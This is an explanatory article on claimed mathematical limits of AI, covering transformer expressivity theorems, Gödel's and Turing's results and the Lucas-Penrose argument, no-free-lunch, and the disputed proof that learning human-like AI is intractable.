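# Mathematical limits on what artificial intelligence can achieve

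## What kinds of mathematical limit are claimed for AI?

Mathematical limits on artificial intelligence are results from logic, computer science and statistics that show that some class of machine cannot do some task. The oldest predate the electronic computer. Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931, and in 1936 Alan Turing described problems that no computing procedure can solve. Since chatbots came into wide use, researchers have added many results about the kind of neural network they use. Critics have cited both old and new results to argue that there is a limit to what the technology can achieve.

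An impossibility theorem is a proof that no system meeting stated assumptions can do a specific thing. A ceiling claim is the broader claim that some property of AI systems sets a level of performance they can never pass. People usually defend a ceiling claim by citing an impossibility theorem, and most of the disagreement is about whether the theorem supports the claim.

### How a language model works

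Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. Almost all current models use a design called the transformer, which passes these lists through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions, a step called attention, and then transforms the result. The last layer uses the list at the final position to produce a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

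A transformer produces each new token in one forward pass, which is a single run from input to output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of what these networks can compute, treats the number of layers as a constant. A longer input gives each layer more work to do in parallel, but it doesn't add sequential steps. Many of the theorems about transformers depend on this fact.

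Training starts with a huge body of text. At each position, the network assigns a probability p to the token that came next and receives a penalty of −log p. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 1 for a token given probability 1/2 and 10 for a token given probability 1/1,024. The loss is the average penalty, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Developers then train the same weights further. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want, using human ratings or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone. So an argument based on the claim that "it only learned to predict the next word" accounts for only the first stage of training.

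Much of the extra computation goes into chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Each token becomes input for the next forward pass, so a thousand tokens require a thousand passes in sequence, with the text holding intermediate results. This partly overcomes the limit of having a fixed number of layers. An agent is a model run in a loop that can also take actions, use tools and react to the results. When the model outputs a request to run a program or search the web, the surrounding software does so and adds the result to the model's input.

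### Five places where a limit might lie

Ceiling claims differ in where they locate the obstacle.

- In what any algorithm can do: Turing proved that no single program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever stop, which makes the question undecidable.
- In the time and memory needed: no known method finds the shortest route through every possible set of cities without a running time that explodes as cities are added, so the problem is, as far as anyone knows, intractable.
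- In the network's design: according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, Binghui Peng and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with too few parameters cannot reliably chain facts together, as in working out when Chopin's father was born from who he was and that man's birth date.
- In the training data: averaged over every pattern the world might conceivably follow, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases, so data alone never justifies one generalisation over another.
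- In the world being predicted: small errors in measuring today's weather grow until a forecast for some later day is no better than a guess, whatever computes it.

Where a limit lies determines what, if anything, would remove it. A new architecture could remove a limit in the network's design, but not a limit on predicting the weather. Some well-known recent claims are easy to place. Vishal Sikka's proof is about the network's design, Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi's "wall" is about the resources that larger models would need, and David Cropley's limit on creativity is about what training on existing text allows. Tom Zahavy's argument that current systems cannot invent new scientific theories is harder to place because it involves both the data and the design.

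*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) instead groups theorems by mechanism, and one of its groups, indistinguishability, spans more than one category in the list above. If two different causes produce identical observations, no amount of data will distinguish them, which could be classed as a limit of the data or of the world. The categories blur together, and an author who writes that a model "cannot learn" something may mean that the training text lacks it, that the network cannot represent it, or that nobody could find it out.

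### Three distinctions, with sorting as the example

Putting a list in order is about as familiar as computing gets, and it is enough to show how a correct theorem can mislead.

Quicksort, a sorting method that Tony Hoare devised in 1959, picks one item, splits the others into those that belong before and after it, and repeats the process on each part. Sorting a million different items with random picks takes about 25 million comparisons on average, but about 500 billion with the unluckiest picks. The larger figure is the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs a problem allows or, here, the unluckiest run. The designers of the Unix operating system made quicksort their standard sorting routine, though anyone who judged it by its worst case would reject it.

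Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, gives more consequential examples. The simplex method, a procedure from the 1940s for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, routinely handles problems with millions of variables. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially, but such problems hardly ever come up in practice. Roughgarden also includes machine learning. Researchers used to dismiss the kind of optimisation involved in training neural networks as intractable, but simple methods turned out to do it well.

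Worst cases do matter when somebody is trying to cause them. In 1998 Doug McIlroy wrote a program that makes up data as a quicksort routine runs and forces the routine to run slowly every time. Roughgarden accordingly makes an exception for security. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly argue only that theorems building on Gödel's and Turing's work rule out a 100% guarantee of security, which is far from showing that a system usually fails.

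Some limits describe behaviour as inputs grow without bound, which can differ from behaviour at the sizes people actually use. The AKS network, a design for sorting hardware, grows more slowly with the length of the list than an older design by Ken Batcher. But Donald Knuth concluded that Batcher's is much better unless the list is too long for all the computers on earth to hold. Theorems about transformers also concern unbounded inputs. Kolaitis and Sengupta let the input grow forever while the number of layers stays the same, though they note that real models have a maximum input length, such as 256,000 tokens. A proof that a fixed network must fail on long enough inputs may not give the length at which it fails, and the survey leaves the link between such worst-case results and real trained models as a central open challenge.

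Models also fail where no theorem requires it. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count strings of identical items with tools switched off. Among the models for which they could fix a boundary, the median lost count at 50 items and the best at 627. No known result predicts or forbids counting at any of these lengths. Across 77 matched pairs, switching on chain of thought left the median unchanged and typically used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan attribute this to the lack of landmarks among identical items, which means a note such as "forty so far" cannot be tied to the place the count had reached.

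People most often miss the distinction between a bare model and a system with tools and verifiers. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) tested how well seven models of the time could sort lists of 2 to 256 items without tools. The models did well on short lists, but on long ones they dropped items and added new ones. Even the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, had trouble returning long lists of random strings intact. This is a sound finding about bare models, but an agent that can run code doesn't need to sort a list in its own forward passes, because it can do so with one line of Python.

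Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites GeneGPT, a model connected to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Lin notes that connecting a model to tools changes the system but not the predictor.

A verifier, a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is correct, can also raise the chance of getting a correct one. A sorted list is easy to check by comparing each item with its neighbour and confirming that the items are the ones that went in. Suppose a model sorts some list correctly half the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is (1/2)¹⁰, less than one in a thousand, and if any succeed, the verifier can pick out a correct one. This method needs a reliable verifier and a success rate above zero. Some systems search for new mathematics under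 the guidance of an automatic evaluator, and Lin similarly describes this approach as strongest where explicit criteria exist and weaker where people dispute what counts as a good answer.

Tools can fail to help when a model corrupts the data it passes to them. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a sequence of identical items into a tool call, and both corrupted it beyond a few hundred items. A sorting program, for example, can't correct a list that was damaged before it arrived. Software that passes the original file directly to the tool avoids this problem, so the outcome depends on the system's design as well as on whether it has tools.

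### Four questions for any claimed limit

Four questions make ceiling claims easier to compare.

1. Is the result proved, and from what assumptions?
2. Do real systems meet those assumptions?
3. Does the limit bind people too?
4. How far above present performance does it lie?

Sorting has an impossibility theorem that can serve as an example. A list of n different items can arrive in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Comparing two items has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. A method that sorts by comparing items therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 18.5 million for a million items.

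That is a complete proof, and it explicitly assumes that the method learns about the order only by comparing pairs. Results about AI are more mixed. Brcic and Yampolskiy's table of impossibility results marks most as proved, though some carry qualifications such as "under strict assumptions". It marks others as unproved, including Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it). Some theorems hold only if a conjecture does. For example, the hardness of the shortest-route problem depends on P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find.

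It can be easy to miss that a theorem's assumptions don't hold. If the million items are whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, a program can count how many there are of each and write them out in order without comparing any two, so the theorem no longer applies. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, presents a proof that a transformer's layer count and width alone set a ceiling on its accuracy. According to the thesis, no amount of training helps past a critical depth of reasoning, which Guo measures at between 19 and 31 across twelve architectures. Guo also reports that systems with tools outperform leading reasoning models on software tasks. So even if the proof is correct, the ceiling applies to a network working alone, not to the tool-using agents a company might deploy.

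The sorting theorem applies to people as well. Someone ordering a shuffled pack by comparing two cards at a time needs as many comparisons as a machine does, so the theorem doesn't show that machines fall short of people. The counting result seems different, since Dai and Fan point out that a person with a pencil has no such limit. But the comparison between person and model is a little uneven, because a person can cross off each item while counting, whereas the models could write notes but could not mark the page.

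Merge sort, another standard method, needs at most about 19 million comparisons to sort a million items, within 3% of the theoretical minimum. Being this close to the limit causes no practical problem. With AI, people often mistake a poor score for a mathematical limit when they hear of a theorem. A Quanta Magazine article from January 2025 set Peng's theorems beside tests by Nouha Dziri's team, in which GPT-4 in early 2023 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and four-digit numbers 4% of the time. Peng's later work with colleagues covers transformers with many layers. It shows that every such transformer has some chained tasks too large for it, but that larger models can solve harder tasks. These results do not place the limit at four-digit multiplication.

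Optimists can make the same mistake in the opposite direction. Kolaitis and Sengupta list proofs that a transformer with unlimited chain of thought can carry out any computation that any computer can. Haotian Ye, who worked on an early result of this type, cautioned in the same Quanta Magazine article that the result describes what a model could do in theory. How much of that a model actually does depends on how developers train it.

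## Do Gödel's and Turing's theorems limit machines more than people?

The theorems that Gödel and Turing proved in the 1930s apply to every computer program, so no new architecture or training method will get around them. They give a reason to expect AI to fall short of human ability only if people are exempt from them, in which case a person can do something that no program ever will.

### The halting problem

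Turing's halting theorem, that no checker can tell for every program and every input whether the program will ever stop, has a short proof.

1. Suppose such a checker exists, and call it H. It always finishes, and it always correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever".
2. A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input, or even take its own text. Write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out what P does when P's input is its own text.
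3. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H answers that D stops, D loops. If H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It can be drawn as a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each cell records whether that row's program stops on that column's text. Given any program's text, D does the opposite of what that program does on it, so D differs from every row in the cell on the diagonal. But if H existed, D would be a program and would have its own row, so H cannot exist. The same construction appears in a proof that language models must hallucinate and in proofs that some questions in physics are undecidable.

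Turing's theorem rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. It doesn't identify any program whose behaviour nobody can work out, and a checker that handles most of the programs people write is still possible. If a program stops, anyone can confirm this by running it and waiting. Confirming that a program will never stop is harder, and can mean solving a difficult mathematical problem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first exception, runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true.

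The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, as Turing (1950) noted. A computer with a fixed amount of memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so a checker could in principle wait for the repeat. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so the wait could be far too long to be useful.

### From halting to incompleteness

A weaker checker, A, may give no answer, but it never outputs "runs forever" for a program that stops. We can build a program D from A much as before. Given a program P, D stops if A outputs "runs forever" for P run on its own text, and otherwise D never stops. If A output "runs forever" for D run on its own text, D would stop and A would be wrong. Since A is never wrong in this way, it never gives that answer, and D does run forever. A therefore cannot report that D runs forever on its own text, although anyone who knows that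 A is reliable can work this out. Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, shows that this result is very close to a general form of Gödel's theorem.

Gödel's own version concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further statements. His first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system F that meets three conditions:

- F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
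- F is computably axiomatised, meaning that a program can check whether a statement is an axiom and whether each step follows the rules.
- F is strong enough to prove basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

For any such system F, there is a statement about whole numbers that F neither proves nor refutes. Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, which turns "this statement has a proof in F" into a claim about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G that is equivalent to "G has no proof in F". If F proved G, F could also verify that proof by calculation and so prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G, so G is true. Proving that F also can't refute G requires a slightly stronger condition than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser later avoided that condition by using a different sentence.

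The theorem fails without these conditions. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including G. A system that takes every truth of arithmetic as an axiom is complete, but no program can recognise its axioms. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is too weak for Gödel's construction and has a complete set of axioms.

By Gödel's second theorem, F cannot prove its own consistency. But F can prove the conditional statement "if F is consistent, then G is true", which is the reasoning of the last few paragraphs in symbols. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, proves that if it is consistent, there is a statement it can't prove. Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, overlooks this in claiming that no finite system, including AI, can originate the theorem that states its own limits.

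### The argument that minds are not machines

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that no machine could be a complete model of the mind. A machine has a fixed set of operations and starting assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true correspond to the theorems of some formal system. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine can't produce as true. Lucas argued that a person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true, so the person is not that machine.

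Lucas described the dispute as a game. The mechanist, who thinks minds are machines, names a machine, and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may add the sentence as an axiom, but that makes a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a routine for adding Gödel sentences indefinitely has one that the routine misses. Lucas accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect, because his argument needed only one thing that a mind could do and the machine could not.

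The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by following any algorithm they could know to be sound, that is, to yield only true statements. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he also claimed that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics.

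### What the critics replied

Turing had answered an argument of this kind, which he called the mathematical objection, eleven years before Lucas published his. He replied that its supporters had only stated, without proof, that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that defeating one machine is a "petty triumph", since another machine might answer a question that the first couldn't. Lucas responded that mechanism is true only if some particular machine can do everything the mind does, so he didn't have to set one mind against all machines. This is a fair answer to the point about other machines, but it doesn't prove that the human intellect escapes the limits.

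That proof is hard to supply because Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To assert G itself, a person has to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that we don't know this if F is supposed to be the person's own reasoning. By Gödel's second theorem, a person who is a consistent formal system can't prove their own consistency, and the first theorem doesn't apply to a person who is an inconsistent one.

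Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system would prove any statement. He also thought that we have to assume our own consistency to think. But an unavoidable assumption can still be false. Lucas himself mentioned naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense and turned out to contain a contradiction.

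A consistent reasoner with one false belief could fall into contradiction by accepting its own Gödel sentence, which Lucas says minds can do. Penrose stated that adding the Gödel sentence to any consistent system leaves it consistent, but Feferman gave a counterexample. Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent is a consistent system, because Peano arithmetic can't refute that axiom. This system's own Gödel sentence amounts to a statement that the system is consistent, so adding it contradicts the axiom.

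A person might also be unable to recognise the formal system that captures their own reasoning. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, argued that if a sound formal system F did capture human reasoning, it would prove "if F is consistent, then G is true" but fail to prove that F is consistent, which doesn't conflict with anything we know about people. Penrose argued that we could see that F is sound by checking its axioms and rules one at a time. Chalmers replied that F might be a simulation of an entire brain, and that expressing it as axioms and rules could make the rules about as complicated as the brain itself. Today's neural networks make this easier to picture. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, observes that no human can look at a chess network's matrices and explain the insight it uses to win.

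Penrose had a subtler argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect F. In Chalmers's simplified version, I suppose that I am F and know it. Since I know that I am sound, I also know that the system made of F plus the statement "I am F" is sound, and so I know that this larger system's Gödel sentence is true. But I am now equivalent to the larger system, which can't prove its Gödel sentence. Penrose blamed the contradiction on the supposition that I am a formal system.

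Chalmers showed that a reasoner's certainty of being sound is enough to produce a contradiction, even without assuming that the reasoner is a computer. Let S be the sentence "I do not believe S". The reasoner can argue that believing S would mean believing something false, so they don't believe S. But this is what S states, so S is true, and now they do believe it. Chalmers concluded that we may be sound but can't know it with complete certainty. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, suspects a fault in Penrose's use of truth. If Penrose relies on an unrestricted notion of truth, as he seems to, his premises are already inconsistent.

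Some of these critics were sympathetic to Penrose's conclusion. Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but thought that the argument from Gödel did not support his view. Rapaport (2022), who argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that AI can succeed, notes that no mathematical argument against computable cognition is generally accepted in the way the halting theorem is.

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable. His theorems don't show which. The logician George Boolos thought there was a gap even in the argument for this conclusion, since it isn't obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine.

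### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, define three properties for AI systems that either answer a question or abstain. They avoid the question of what minds are.

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. If it behaves randomly, any answer that it has some chance of giving must be correct.
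- A group of people trust a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate, whether because of a proof, a record of tests or a mistake.
- A system is a human-level reasoner if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. The main proof uses the task of checking whether a program is well-behaved, meaning it stops on every input. For a given AI system A, they write a program called Gödel_program. It takes as input a program P and a trace, a step-by-step record of A examining P. Gödel_program first checks that the trace records a possible run of A and that the run ends with A declaring P well-behaved. If either check fails, it stops at once. Otherwise, it runs P on the same input and then returns a different output from P's.

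If A is accurate, Gödel_program always stops, because it only runs programs that A has correctly declared well-behaved. Now suppose A could declare Gödel_program itself well-behaved, and we gave Gödel_program its own text and the trace of A's run that declared this. Gödel_program would have to stop with an output different from its own output on the same input, which is impossible. So A can never declare Gödel_program well-behaved, but people who trust A can, because A's accuracy implies that the program always stops.

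Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a related result that doesn't depend on programs that run forever. For any number of steps T, they construct a program for which there is a short proof, assuming A is accurate, that it won't stop within T steps. But A can't correctly report this without running for nearly T steps. They also extend the original result to other properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever enters a state its designers have defined as harmful.

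Retraining A to recognise its Gödel_program produces a new system with a new Gödel_program, much as in Lucas's game. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst cases and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They speculate that this kind of self-reference might come up in practice, since people may ask general-purpose systems about programs that call those same systems.

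### Holding people to the same definitions

The human proof that Gödel_program is well-behaved assumes that A is accurate. The people involved may never have proved this, but the definition of trust lets them assume it. A might also be able to prove that if A is accurate, then Gödel_program is well-behaved, but the task doesn't accept conditional answers. If A answered "well-behaved" anyway, Gödel_program would run itself endlessly when given the trace of that answer, which would make the answer false.

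People and other AI systems escape this because Gödel_program is built around A's runs, not theirs. If system B takes A's accuracy as a premise, it can certify A's Gödel_program with the same short proof, although B will have a Gödel_program of its own. So the theorem distinguishes a system from outsiders who assume it is accurate, whether they are people or machines.

We can also put a person in A's place. Imagine a mathematician who never makes a mistake about programs and whose colleagues trust her. If some program could reproduce her reasoning, the construction would yield a program that she can't certify but her colleagues can. She would then not be a human-level reasoner by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition. If no program could reproduce her reasoning, the construction wouldn't apply to her, but that is the claim Lucas and Penrose were trying to prove.

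The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave a simpler example that doesn't treat the person as a program. It is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, but everyone else can see that it is true. Few people would conclude from this that Lucas's mind was less capable than theirs.

The definition of human-level reasoning is also more demanding than the name suggests, because a system must be able to solve every problem that any human can provably solve. No individual mathematician comes close to that. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a real contrast, but it isn't between people and machines. They say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior, and that their result leaves room for looser versions of the three properties that could still be useful.

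### Systems that are sometimes wrong

The theorem applies only to accurate systems, which by definition cannot make mistakes. This excludes an ordinary language model working alone. If the software samples from the model's full range of next tokens, every wrong verdict has some chance of appearing.

Mistakes also undermine the human side of the contrast. Suppose that once in a million runs, A certifies a program that loops on every input. Given the trace of that run, Gödel_program will start the looping program and never stop. Anyone who trusted A and concluded that Gödel_program always stops would be wrong, even though they followed the proof correctly.

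Panigrahy and Sharan prove a version that allows for some error. In it, A must always finish and must be calibrated, meaning that if A answers "halts" with probability p, the program's actual chance of halting is within 0.25 of p, and similarly for "does not halt". For any such A, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but A always abstains on it. Calibration is a weaker requirement than perfect accuracy, but it must hold for every program and input, so a system that is badly wrong about a few strange programs doesn't meet it.

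Lucas claimed that a fallible machine that corrects itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. This holds if the machine eventually marks some statements as final, but not if it can always revise its statements. For example, a program can guess "runs forever" about any program it examines, start running that program, and change the guess to "stops" if the program stops. It revises each guess at most once, and each guess is eventually right. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because the guessing program never marks "runs forever" as final. Scientists and mathematicians also revise their conclusions, so such a machine is arguably a better comparison with people than one that must never be wrong.

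### Why a proof search can still be powerful

Proofs are much easier to check than to find. Nesterov attributes to David Hilbert the definition of a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check this mechanically. It can also generate every possible sequence in order of length and check each one, so it will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. Incompleteness only affects statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The search continues forever on those statements, and no general test can determine when to stop it.

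The practical obstacle is the size of the search. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings that are 100 symbols long, and interesting proofs are usually much longer. Feferman said it would be ridiculous to think mathematicians search in this way, and credited their success to heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration. He added that machines could not share this kind of understanding. He offered no theorem to support this, and AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics.

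An AI system can use a proof checker to verify a neural network's suggestions. If the checker has no bugs and the axioms are true, the system never certifies a false theorem. Gödel's theorem then applies to it, so it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. Mathematicians can't prove this from the same axioms either. They can adopt stronger axioms, and so can the system's designers.

Little of ordinary mathematics lies beyond this boundary. Feferman reports that relatively weak formal systems are enough for most everyday mathematics, and that all the mathematics used in science appears to fit in a system reducible to Peano arithmetic. If a theorem follows from the accepted axioms, incompleteness does not prevent a program from finding a proof, though the time needed might.

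## Is it provably impossible to learn human-level intelligence from data?

A program with human-level abilities could exist even if no training method could find it from data in a reasonable time. Several researchers claim to have proved that no method can.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem sets a basic limit on learning from examples. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* (Grigoryan, 2026) credits it to David Wolpert in 1996. An example with only four inputs shows how it works.

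Suppose a forager knows of four kinds of mushroom: small red, small brown, large red and large brown. She has learnt that the small red ones are poisonous and the small brown ones are safe, and she now has to predict whether each large kind is poisonous. She could go by colour and predict that the large red ones are poisonous and the large brown ones are safe, or she could predict the opposite. The table gives the number of correct predictions she would make each way in each of the four possible cases.

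| Large red | Large brown | Going by colour | Predicting the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous | Safe | 2 | 0 |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Poisonous | 0 | 2 |
| Average | | 1 | 1 |

Every other rule also averages one correct prediction out of two. Large red mushrooms are poisonous in two of the four rows and safe in the other two, so any prediction about them is right in two rows, and the same is true of large brown ones. What the forager knows about small mushrooms makes no difference. The same counting works for any number of inputs. If u of them are unseen, there are 2ᵘ ways to label them, and any prediction about an unseen input is right in half of those.

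This result depends on giving every row equal weight. If colour usually goes with poison, the first row is more likely than the last, and judging by colour is the better rule. Grigoryan points out that the averaging argument fails once we expect anything informative about the world, such as that similar inputs tend to have similar outputs.

Giving every labelling equal weight amounts to assuming the world has almost no patterns. The Kolmogorov complexity of a list is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a list of 1,000 labels that alternate between yes and no. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of that length but fewer than 2⁹⁸¹ programs of 980 bits or less, so fewer than one list in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. Nearly all the rest look like coin tosses, and they dominate the theorem's average, whereas photographs and English sentences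 compress well.

Learning works when a learner's inductive bias, the assumptions that make it prefer some generalisations over others, suits the patterns in the world. Classifying things by colour is one inductive bias. Convolutional neural networks, which are designed to process images, have a more useful one. They apply the same small pattern detector at every position in a picture, which builds in the assumption that an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. A network without this assumption would have to learn what an eye looks like separately for each part of the picture.

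The no free lunch theorem applies to people too. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* describes a paper that uses the theorem to criticise definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with the full range of human abilities. Some definitions require success at any task, which the theorem rules out. The paper argues that human intelligence isn't general in this sense either, because evolution specialised it. So the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from matching people at the things people do, though it is an obstacle to a learner that is best at everything.

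### The Ingenia theorem

A more ambitious argument assumes that there is a pattern to find. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, even under ideal conditions.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as time allows. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so at least one program that behaves like a human exists.

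They call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning and define it as follows.

- A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a member of some finite set B.
- The examples come from a distribution D, which sets how often each pair of situation and behaviour turns up.
- For each situation s, the set Bₛ contains the behaviours that a human might show.
- The engineer wants a program A, no longer than K bits, that takes a situation and outputs a behaviour.
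- A learning method succeeds if, with probability at least δ(n), it finds a program A for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the score that a random choice of behaviour would get. Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be small, but they must be non-negligible, meaning that for large n they are at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d.

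This is a very low standard. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice scores 25%. With ε(n) = 1/n and situations 100 bits long, a program that scored 26% would meet it. With δ(n) = 1/n as well, the learning method would need to find such a program in only one run out of 100.

The proof that no fast method can clear even this bar uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw examples that each consist of an n-bit input and a yes-or-no label, and knows that one of two cases holds:

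- Perfect: some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly.
- Chance: no program of at most k bits does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The most that any can score is 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With n = 100 and c = 1/2, this is 1/2 + 1/1,024.

The solver has to say which case it is. The output of a good cipher suggests why the two cases are hard to tell apart. A short program produces it exactly, yet it looks random to anyone without the key. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, assuming a version of the P ≠ NP conjecture that also covers methods that use randomness.

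Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction.

1. Suppose a fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give its examples to M, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours. Set the size limit K equal to k.
3. M outputs a program. Test it on fresh examples and record its score.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score. If M succeeds in one run out of 100, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%.
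5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "Perfect". Otherwise, answer "Chance".

In the Perfect case, a suitable program exists, so in at least one run M will almost certainly find a program that beats a coin toss. In the Chance case, no program of the permitted size can beat a coin toss. The procedure therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so M can't exist.

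Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual use but is "wrong in exponentially many situations". They extend this conclusion to models of single abilities such as language, perception and reasoning. They also argue that engineers can't get around the theorem by building these abilities separately, because a fast way to build the parts and combine them would be a fast method for the whole task. In their view, anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough.

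Their objection to treating AI systems as explanations of the human mind doesn't depend on the theorem. A system could predict behaviour well without explaining it. In a news article from Radboud University, they compare this to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone knew what caused them.

### Whose behaviour is the proof about?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found an error in how the proof uses D. The informal account of AI-by-Learning describes D as the distribution of human behaviour. But in step 2 of the argument, M receives examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, which could come from any distribution that a fast program can sample. There is no reason to expect a method that learns human behaviour to work on those examples.

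The appendix to the original proof avoids the gap by requiring M to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof can then work, but it concerns a method that can learn any efficiently computable pattern. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some such patterns are too hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues needed to show that human behaviour is one of these hard patterns.

This gap matters because human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules, and their writing is mostly grammatical. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has stressed the restriction to distributions that a fast program can sample. Guerzhoy replies that this doesn't exclude much, since a fast program can also produce strings that no human would ever write.

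He shows that the argument, if sound, would also prove that nobody can learn to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in a reasonable time. Yet a convolutional network learnt to classify them well in 2012. Replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof leaves every step the same, because the mathematics never uses any fact about humans. The same substitution works for the task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. That task is easy for pictures of any size, so a defender could not answer this objection just by suggesting that the 2012 network somehow solved an intractable problem.

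The mistake is like judging quicksort by its worst case. Guerzhoy compares it to a mistake about satisfiability, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every condition in a list holds. The general problem is intractable if P ≠ NP, but a fast method always works when no condition mentions more than two variables. A particular list may therefore be easy even though the general problem is hard.

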